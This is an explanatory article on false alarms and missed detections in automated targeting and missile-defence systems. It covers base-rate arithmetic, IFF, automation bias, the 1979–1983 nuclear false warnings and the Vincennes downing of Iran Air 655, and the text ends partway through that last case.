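# Errors in automated targeting and missile defence, and how error rates bear on deployment

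## How automated weapons find and identify targets, and how their errors are counted

Automated targeting systems are sensors and computers that detect objects in a stream of data, identify them, and then recommend an attack or carry one out. Armed forces have used them for decades. The older systems listed in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, include Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at close range; Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers; and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Each can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Newer software searches drone video and satellite images for things that people may later decide to bomb.

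All automated targeting and missile defence systems make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report of a threat or target where there is none, including when the system mistakes a harmless object, such as an airliner, for a hostile one. A missed detection is a failure to report a real threat. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. How far a commander can safely let a system act by itself depends on both error rates, how many harmless objects are around, and whether the people checking the system's output catch its errors.

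### From a radar echo to a missile launch

When a friendly fighter flies home past an air-defence battery, the battery goes through a series of steps, which the military calls a kill chain, before it shoots at the fighter or correctly leaves it alone. The US Air Force Academy teaches its cadets several versions. Its *Operational Risk Management in Integrated Air Defense Systems and Operational Cyber* has eight steps and its *Kill Chain Explorer* has five. The divisions between steps are somewhat arbitrary, and in practice the computer repeats most of the steps whenever new data comes in.

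To detect a target, the radar first sends out pulses and receives echoes, along with noise, weather, birds and other people's transmissions. The software therefore counts a signal as an object only if it is stronger than a set cut-off. If the cut-off is too low, the software reports noise as aircraft, and if it is too high, the software misses small or distant missiles.

The software then joins successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and course. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists this as a separate step between detecting an aircraft and identifying it. Most mistakes at this step are record-keeping errors. For example, two aircraft that cross can exchange labels, or one aircraft that two radars detect can become two tracks. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes an Aegis setting that removes tracks from the display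 when they match preset criteria for clutter such as weather. This keeps the screen readable but could presumably also remove the track of a real object.

Classification means deciding what kind of object the track is. The computer compares speed, altitude, course and radio emissions with stored data on aircraft and missiles. Some radars can do better with a technique called jet engine modulation, described by the Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The turning parts of an engine leave a pattern in the echo, which the computer compares with stored templates. The board calls this a statistical process, and its typical error is to match the wrong template. For example, a fighter that dives towards the radar may look more like a missile than like the average aircraft.

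Identification means deciding whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral. The main tool for this is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an interrogator sends a coded radio query and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded answer. The system that US forces, their allies and civil aviation share uses 1030 megahertz for queries and 1090 megahertz for answers. Military modes use encryption, partly to stop an enemy from faking an answer but mainly, according to the Defense Science Board, to stop the enemy from using the replies to find the aircraft.

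The name IFF is misleading, because the system identifies only friends. The board wrote that an aircraft which does not reply is "not a friend, but not necessarily a hostile", but even "not a friend" is too strong, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or the wrong code also gives no valid reply. Crews under pressure may not have time to make this distinction. In a 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, the US Navy warned that the IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning, then told crews who were short of time to assume that a contact without the correct response was an enemy.

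Encryption has improved, but IFF still identifies only friends. American forces used an encrypted version called Mode 4 from the 1960s. Asia Times reports that its code changed once a day, while the code of its successor, Mode 5, changes every few seconds. The manufacturer RTX says new Mode 4 keys stopped being issued in June 2020. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, says Mode 5 is meant to identify friendly platforms that carry a transponder, and that other techniques must identify enemies and neutrals. It is also unclear how well IFF works in the field. In 1996 the board heard conflicting accounts of the American system's performance and asked for a thorough evaluation.

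A force can demand more evidence before it shoots. In the 1991 Gulf War, American rules for air-to-air combat required the absence of a friendly reply, a positive sign that the aircraft was hostile, and confirmation from an outside source such as a radar plane. No coalition aircraft was lost to friendly fire in that war, though the rules were not the only reason. So few Iraqi aircraft threatened the coalition that its ground and ship batteries could hold their fire against aircraft altogether, and the board thought that friendly fire from those batteries could have become a serious problem if the Iraqis had flown more. The rules also kept the F-18 fighter out of the air battle, because it lacked the equipment to satisfy them. The United States afterwards planned to spend more than $200 million on interrogators for 450 F-18s.

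If the fighter in the example still counts as a threat after these steps, the computer ranks it against other threats and recommends an engagement. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a memoir by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that in semi-automatic mode the operator has to authorise the shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. The crew can also abort the missile in flight. Aegis has equivalent settings.

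The crew approving a recommendation can also make errors, by rejecting a correct one or accepting a wrong one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Researchers have measured automation bias in experiments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), for example, tested cadets of the US Military Academy.

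How much human attention a fighter gets can depend on how the computer classified it much earlier. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton cites a US Army manual under which Patriot crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce friendly fire. The system typically engages ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, in automatic mode. The rule is sensible, but it protects an aircraft only while the computer classifies it as an aircraft.

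Because each step depends on the one before, no later step can catch a missile that the radar fails to detect unless another sensor picks it up. A false alarm must pass every remaining step before it can kill anyone. The Defense Science Board compared identification to a layered defence, in which a wrongful shot is a "leaker" that gets through every layer. The comparison holds only if the layers are independent. Suppose three checks each let through one false alarm in ten. If they rest on independent evidence, one in a thousand gets past all three. If two of the checks are people who read the computer's label off a screen and agree with it, one in ten gets past.

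### How long people have to decide

In air and missile defence, the whole sequence can take seconds. Hawley is not enthusiastic about automatic mode, but he accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for people to take a direct part in them. So the argument is mostly about which tracks the system should engage automatically.

Early-warning systems use satellites and long-range radars to watch for missile launches and report them to commanders, who may have to choose a response within minutes, before the warheads land. These systems do not fire weapons, so their false alarms are dangerous because of what people might do in response. There is usually a little time to look for confirmation from a different sensor.

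Decision-support systems for planned strikes are software that gathers data and proposes or ranks targets, while people decide whether to attack. They allow anything from minutes to days for this, though people may not use the time to check the targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the American version. Image-recognition models find possible targets in drone or satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around them, and human analysts check the labels. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike by time, distance and fuel, and a user picks one and orders the attack in the same program. CSIS reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how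 long anyone looked at each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets long before.

Identification is also a different problem on the ground. The Defense Science Board observed that civil aviation is the only case in which potential neutral victims have paid for a means of identifying themselves. A truck or a school has no transponder, so an analyst has to infer who is using it from pictures, intercepted signals and databases.

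### Written rules and learned classifiers

Computers can sort objects into classes using either handwritten rules or machine learning. *Understanding AI Technology* (Allen, 2020), a guide for Pentagon officials, calls the first kind of system a handcrafted knowledge system. It is essentially a very long list of if-then instructions written by programmers. A hypothetical air defence rule might class an object as a ballistic missile if it descends at more than a certain angle and a certain speed. In machine learning, engineers collect many examples, often labelled by people, and an algorithm adjusts a statistical model until its outputs fit them. The Patriot and Aegis systems in the older accidents used handwritten rules, while the models that put boxes around vehicles in drone video learned from examples.

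The difference between hand-written rules and learned models matters most after an error. With hand-written rules, an investigator who has the code and the recorded data can find out which rule the track satisfied, and a programmer can change it. A learned model has no such rule to find, so engineers often cannot explain a particular mistake. They can measure how often the model errs on a test set and retrain it on more examples, but retraining may cause it to misidentify objects it used to get right.

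Allen warns that a learned model performs well only if its training data matches the data in real use "very, very closely". Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it. For example, a model that learned to recognise tanks from summer photographs may do badly in snow. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute whom Brookings quotes, thinks some distribution shift is unavoidable in war, because a battlefield always varies more than the limited sample of data used to develop the system.

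The record of the older systems is still relevant, but Hawley complains that promoters of new automation either don't know it or assume that it no longer applies. One of the contractor's engineers told him that Patriot's automatic mode had inherited its engagement logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in a more cluttered sky where mistakes in classification and identification are considerably more likely. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. They involved no machine learning, but the problem was very close to distribution shift, because the Army was using rules suited to one set of conditions in another.

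Both the old systems and the new are brittle, and both are hard to supervise because they are nearly always right. The arithmetic of false alarms is also the same whether a programmer or a training algorithm drew the boundary between "missile" and "aircraft". But people can't settle an argument about a new system by reading its code, as they could with an old one.

### What an error rate means

Four quantities do most of the work. The detection rate is the share of real threats that the system reports. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it wrongly reports as threats. Precision is the share of its reported threats that are real, which is what an operator looking at an alert wants to know. The base rate is the share of real threats among everything the system observes, and people tend to forget it, perhaps because it is a fact about the sky and appears on no manufacturer's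 data sheet. The four fit together like this:

precision = (detection rate × hostile tracks) / (detection rate × hostile tracks + false alarm rate × harmless tracks)

A hypothetical system detects 99% of hostile tracks and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If it observes 10 hostile tracks and 10,000 friendly ones, it will produce on average 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 true alerts and 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 9.9 / 19.9, or just under 50%. An operator who approves every alert will therefore attack roughly as many friends as enemies. This happens even when the system works as specified, because friendly tracks outnumber hostile ones by a thousand to one. The Defense Science Board (2005) put the actual ratio for Patriot in Iraq in 2003 at about 4,000 to 1.

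Most classifiers, hand-written or learned, produce a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. If the scores of hostile and friendly tracks overlap at all, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the system miss more hostile tracks, and lowering it does the opposite. The table below continues the invented example, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

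| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Threats missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 1% | 9.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 9% |
| Middle | 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 50% |
| High | 95.5% | 0.01% | 9.55 | 1 | 0.45 | 91% |

Moving from the middle setting to the high one removes nine false alerts and adds 0.35 missed missiles. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake would do, which differs between a ship that one missile could sink and a battery beside a busy air corridor. In 1996 the board described the same trade-off in terms of casualties. A force that never fires kills none of its own people but loses many to the enemy, while one that fires at everything kills many of its own. Total losses are lowest somewhere in between, so the policy with the fewest friendly-fire deaths is usually not the one with the fewest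 deaths overall. Better identification reduces both kinds of error at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. The board admitted that no commander has these curves in front of him and that he has to use his judgment.

Many systems attach a confidence level to each report, and calibration describes how well that confidence matches how often the system is right. If a system is well calibrated, nine in ten of the tracks it marks as 90% likely to be hostile are hostile. Calibration can fail even when the classifier hasn't changed. Suppose engineers test the invented system at its middle setting on equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks. Almost 99.9% of its alerts will be correct, so they might reasonably have it display that figure beside each alert. In the field, with a thousand friendly tracks for every hostile one, half the alerts would be wrong, but the system would still display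 the same figure.

Single figures for "accuracy" are even worse. If accuracy means the share of all tracks that the system classifies correctly, the invented system scores 99.899%. A device that never raises an alert scores slightly higher, at 99.900%, because it gets all 10,000 friendly tracks right and only the 10 hostile ones wrong. Readers can learn very little from an accuracy figure unless the source explains which objects it counted and in what proportions.

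The unit used to count errors matters just as much. Suppose the system examines each of the 10,000 friendly tracks a hundred times. The same 10 false alerts are then 0.1% of tracks but 0.001% of observations. They are also half of all alerts, and if the traffic is spread over five days, they come to two a day. All four figures are correct, but someone selling the system would choose a different one from a critic. The number of flights and the number of observations can differ widely in practice. In 2003 coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights over Iraq, but the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries had possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". The simple arithmetic also assumes that errors fall at random, which they may not. An aircraft with a faulty transponder that flies the same route home every evening may pose the same identification problem to the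 same battery every time.

Official documents are not always clear about how errors are counted. In the early 1990s the US military ran tests in which missile batteries and fighters shared the same airspace. The 1996 board reported simulated friendly-fire levels above 30% in some cases, so high that it declined to take them seriously as absolute numbers. The passage does not specify whether this means 30% of all shots, of the friendly aircraft in the exercise, or of all the aircraft "shot down", which would be very different results.

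## False warnings of nuclear attack, 1979–1983

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so the base rate so far is zero and every warning of an attack has been false. The precision of the warning systems, meaning the share of their warnings that were correct, is therefore also zero. Even an excellent system would have the same precision, so this doesn't show that the systems are bad. It does give the officers monitoring them good reason to doubt any alarm, though they can't assume that the next one is false.

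### How the American system worked

Around 1980 the United States relied on two kinds of sensor to detect a missile attack. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars tracked the missile itself. Computers compared each heat signature with stored signatures of Soviet missiles, using rules that programmers had written rather than machine learning. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), put the flight time of a land-based Soviet missile at about 30 minutes. The satellites would detect it shortly after launch and the northern radars several minutes later.

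Submarines could fire from much closer. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a history based on declassified documents, the radars that watched for submarine launches in the late 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning. It also quotes Robert Gates, a White House aide in the late 1970s and later Secretary of Defense, who estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

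NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, received the data. It passed its analysis to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. If something looked odd, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" followed, bringing in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step, a "missile attack conference", would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater reported that nobody had ever called one as of October 1980.

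### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the other command posts showed a mass Soviet attack. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, described the false alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). He wrote that NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A later National Security Archive summary gives 1,400 ballistic missiles, which need not conflict with Brown's figure, since he counted only those launched from submarines.

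NORAD was testing software on the same system it used for live warnings, and the test included a simulated attack. Part of the simulation reached the live display, and the system automatically sent it on to the other posts, as it would a real warning. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats a version of this story. The National Security Archive calls the story a distortion. Hartinger (1980), a letter from NORAD's commander after four months of investigation, reported that testers could not reproduce the exact failure. The letter left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

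Nobody knows exactly how the test data reached the live system, but it could do so only because the test and live systems shared equipment. NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, they funded a new test facility. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put its cost at $16 million.

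NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, because the test data was designed to look like a real one. But SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from some of the sensors, and within a minute, according to Brown, officers there noticed that the two sources disagreed. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment, so the two figures may measure different intervals.

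Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Accounts differ on whether US forces went on alert. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) claims that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, whereas Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites a New York Times report of a "low level alert" at missile bases. Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered US nuclear forces to a higher state of alert. The memo is the best of these sources, though Brown had a reason to reassure the president.

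### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a circuit in the device that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so different command posts received different numbers.

The first error, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. The second began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The timeline below comes mainly from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter.

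| Minutes after the first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 missiles, then 200 | SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| Under 2 | | SAC told bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 missiles, supposedly from the northern radars | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles | The duty officer called a missile display conference |
| Shortly afterwards | Pentagon: 220 land-based missiles, all of which had already landed | The duty officer called a threat assessment conference |
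| 32 | | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 | | SAC ended its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers had three clues that the warning was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. The officers could presumably also disprove the 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Duty officers called the more senior conference mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming.

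NORAD's screens never showed the false missiles, because its data reached them by another route. NORAD could therefore tell SAC, when it phoned to ask, that its screens showed no attack, but it could not see what it was sending to everyone else. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. Engineers had installed a software fix by then, but it failed to stop the error. SAC saw 2,000 missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

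The press blamed a 46-cent chip, as did an engineering analysis listed by Hart and Goldwater, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. GAO put more weight on the lack of software checks on outgoing messages. That seems the better diagnosis, because chips sometimes fail, and a system with 84 computers in which one wrong digit could turn a line check into an attack warning was going to produce a false warning eventually. NORAD afterwards changed the format of the line checks and added a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

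The best-known story from these months is hard to date. Gates recounts that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive and Inter Press Service date the calls to November 1979, while the arms-control advocate Daryl Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The time of night fits the June alarm well, but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits the November one.

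Sources disagree about how dangerous the false warnings were. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States anywhere near nuclear war, arguing that people had judged the data correctly and that starting a bomber's engines is very different from sending it to attack. An opinion piece in Warrior Maven relies on their report to call the claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated. But in 1985 GAO told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

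The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, asks what would have happened if the same errors had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. The question matters because, although the officers did well in 1979 and 1980, the errors were easy to check and no immediate crisis made an attack seem likely.

### How often the alarms came

Hart and Goldwater published counts for the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980. The monthly rates below are their totals divided by the number of months.

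| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 | 206 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 | 8.2 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 3,703 routine conferences dealt with events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, so their total is not a count of false alarms. Some took place only because staff had moved or adjusted a sensor. The 147 conferences on possible threats are closer to what most people mean by false alarms, though some of them may have concerned real missiles. A background note released by the National Security Archive mentions about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, which duty officers generally dismissed quickly because the missiles were not heading towards North America.

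The four threat assessment conferences averaged one every four and a half months, though all of them fell within eight months. Computers or communications equipment caused those of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces fired four real missiles from near the Kuril Islands as training. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The system had detected the launch correctly but could not yet predict where that missile would land.

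GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June, probably by mistake. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that afternoon, reported that officers had stopped the alarm before it reached that level, and Brown's account agrees.

These rates count meetings, so the six-second error of 28 May doesn't appear among the threat conferences, although it came from the same fault as the two alarms that followed. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false data from its computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen told the senators that such data might appear two or three times a year. The counts also omit the number of harmless heat sources the satellites examined, so nobody can calculate a strict false alarm rate from them. Evaluations of possible threats rose from 6.5 a month in 1979 to 11.5 in early 1980, but the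 published figures don't show whether the sensors had become more sensitive or there were more events to detect.

The counts also don't measure missed detections. The senators asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

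Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning centre near Moscow received a satellite alert that the United States had launched a missile. Four more alerts followed within minutes. The satellite was part of Oko, a new system that monitored American missile fields for the heat of rocket motors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) mistakenly calls the system a radar, which is confusing because Soviet radars were the separate check on the satellites.

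The usual technical explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an unlucky angle, and Oko classified the bright spots as rocket plumes. This failure differed from the two large American alarms at NORAD, where the sensors had been right and the false missile data entered further along in the system.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was genuine, and he reported that it was false. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had decided within about five minutes. In 2013 he told the BBC that a red screen had displayed the word "launch" and the computer had rated the reliability of the warning as "highest". He said he doubted the warning because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, the system was new and he did not trust it, and nothing else confirmed the launches. But ground radar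 can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so the lack of radar confirmation in the first minutes proved very little. Petrov said he only became sure some 23 minutes later, when nothing had landed.

A retired Soviet general, Yury Votintsev, also described the alarm in the 1990s, but the accounts of Petrov's reasoning and doubts come from his own interviews, given many years later. Much of the popular claim that he saved the world also rests on those interviews, because it assumes that his superiors would have believed the satellites if he had. He had no authority to launch anything. Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia would have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so, and neither version is easy to test. But relations were terrible, as Soviet fighters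 had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, so Petrov did not have the calm that helped the Americans.

### Why two sensors are better than one, and when they aren't

The American rule was to seek confirmation from a sensor that works on a different physical principle. Sunlight on a cloud may trigger a false alarm in a heat detector, but it gives no radar echo. In 1960 the moon caused a false alarm on an American radar in Greenland, though it looks nothing like a rocket motor in satellite data.

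Requiring two sensors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms if their errors are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite and a radar each produce one false attack warning a month, and that officers believe a warning only if both report it in the same ten-minute period. A 30-day month has 4,320 such periods, so each sensor has a 1 in 4,320 chance of giving a false warning in any one of them. The chance that both do so is that number squared, so a joint false alarm would occur on average once every 4,320 months, or 360 years.

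Now suppose that both sensors send their data through one computer, and that once every two years a fault in the computer produces a false report of an attack from both. Joint false alarms would then occur about once every two years, or 180 times as often. Improving either sensor would barely reduce them, because the computer would cause nearly all of them.

The satellites and the main radar for submarine missiles sent data directly to all four command posts, but every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which passed on the results. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles attributed to the northern radars in June 1980, SAC had no direct feed from those radars to compare it with. It could check the warning against the satellite data and by telephone.

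The confirmation process worked as intended on 3 October 1979, when one of three West Coast radars reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that he found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing, so the duty officer did not escalate the alarm. The radar had detected a falling rocket body.

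"High confidence" here, like "highest" on Petrov's screen, apparently meant that the equipment was working or that the signal matched a stored pattern. It could not have been a calibrated estimate of the chance of an attack, because there had been no attacks to calibrate it on.

Requiring two sensors to agree also has drawbacks. If each detects 99% of real missiles and their misses are independent, both will detect only about 98%, so the share of missed missiles roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Waiting several minutes for a radar to confirm an attack is tolerable when a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, but could use up most of the warning time if the missile is launched from a submarine close to the coast.

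### Machine learning and human control since 2024

Governments have published little about machine learning in missile warning, and no error rates that outsiders could check. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued that AI would help commanders by sorting data faster but must never make nuclear decisions for them.

Several states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time that China had agreed to this with the United States.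 A month later Congress used the annual defence act to make it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which the United States and Russia voted against.

Russia has made no comparable pledge, and it inherited Perimeter, a 1980s Soviet system. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a bunker could use Perimeter to launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and no contact with the leadership.

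The US–China statement is not a treaty, has no means of verification, and concerns only the final decision. Humans kept control of that decision in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and the danger each time was that they might make it based on false information. The American wording of 2022 is better on this point because "informing" a decision plausibly covers the warning system, but it doesn't specify what the human in the loop has to check.

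The case for faster warning is serious. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that submarine missiles could quickly destroy much of the warning and command system, so every minute before then mattered. Earlier detection would give bombers more time to escape and a president more time to think. Software that combined more sensors could also reduce false alarms, provided that the sensors stayed independent.

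Faster warning makes everyone safer if people use the extra minutes to check the warning. But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, argued that the United States weakened its safeguards in the late 1970s when it built its war plans around "launch under attack", which means firing missiles before the enemy's warheads land. Such a plan creates constant pressure to use the extra time for launching. Planned US homeland missile defences would add interceptors that need the same warnings within minutes.

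No recordings of a real nuclear attack exist, so engineers would have to train a learned model on test launches of a few missiles and on simulations of large attacks. Such a model would probably have classified the data of 9 November 1979 as an attack with high confidence, because they also came from a simulation of a large attack.

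## Two airliners shot down by air defences: Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752

Air-defence missile crews often have less time to check an alarm than the officers of 1979 and 1980 had, and they can fire the missiles themselves. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit mistook Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 for a cruise missile and shot it down near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. The Iranian unit's missile system, a 1986 design, presumably followed hand-written rules, as the Aegis system on the Vincennes did.

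### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iraq had hit USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, and American captains had since received clearer authority to fire first. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civil airport, and commanders had warned of Iranian attacks around the 4 July weekend.

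The Vincennes was also already fighting Iranian gunboats. It had opened fire on them at 06:43 UTC, four minutes before the airliner took off. At 06:50 a round jammed in one of its two guns, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots so that it could use the other. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room from which the captain ran the battle.

The table compares the ship's recorded data with what people reported and did. Ranges are in nautical miles.

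| Time (UTC) | Range | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or done by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | New track with a civil transponder code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, climbing, same code | An operator reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet, climbing | The ship tells headquarters it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain decides to wait |
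| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, climbing | Soon afterwards an operator reports a descent |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet, climbing | The ship launches two missiles |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

### How the airliner became an F-14

A transponder can answer identification friend or foe (IFF) queries in several modes. All aircraft use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code throughout, and Aegis recorded nothing else from it. But the identification operator was also using a separate indicator, which showed replies from one chosen patch of sky. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The patch did not move with the aircraft, so the indicator was still querying the area around the airport after the airliner had left.

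The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the sea surface. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered the query with a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator attributed the reply to the airliner and announced it over the internal voice circuit, and someone tagged the track "F-14" on the ship's large displays.

The crew had several chances to catch the mistake. Another operator queried the track again and received only Mode III. The identification operator had checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, adds in *The Fog of War* that the room was dark and that Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. One officer jumped up and told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this,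 but the crew did not change the aircraft's label.

Recent experience also suggested, wrongly, that the aircraft was military. In the month before the accident, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and 125 of those aircraft were Iranian military while only two were commercial. But crews challenged only aircraft that worried them, so these figures are a poor guide to how much of the overall traffic was military. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in one week that July, and ten were scheduled from Bandar Abbas on the day of the accident.

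The crew of Flight 655 did not answer the ship's warnings. Cox counts seven on the military distress frequency, three on the civil one and none on air traffic control frequencies. Some addressed an "Iranian F-14" and others an "unknown aircraft". Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and with two control centres. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June a British Airways flight nearly hit another airliner after following a different American warship's instruction to turn.

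### The descent that never happened

Recorded data show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit. But when it was about 15 miles away, one operator, the tactical information coordinator, began to report that it was descending, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Three others supported his account, though perhaps not independently.

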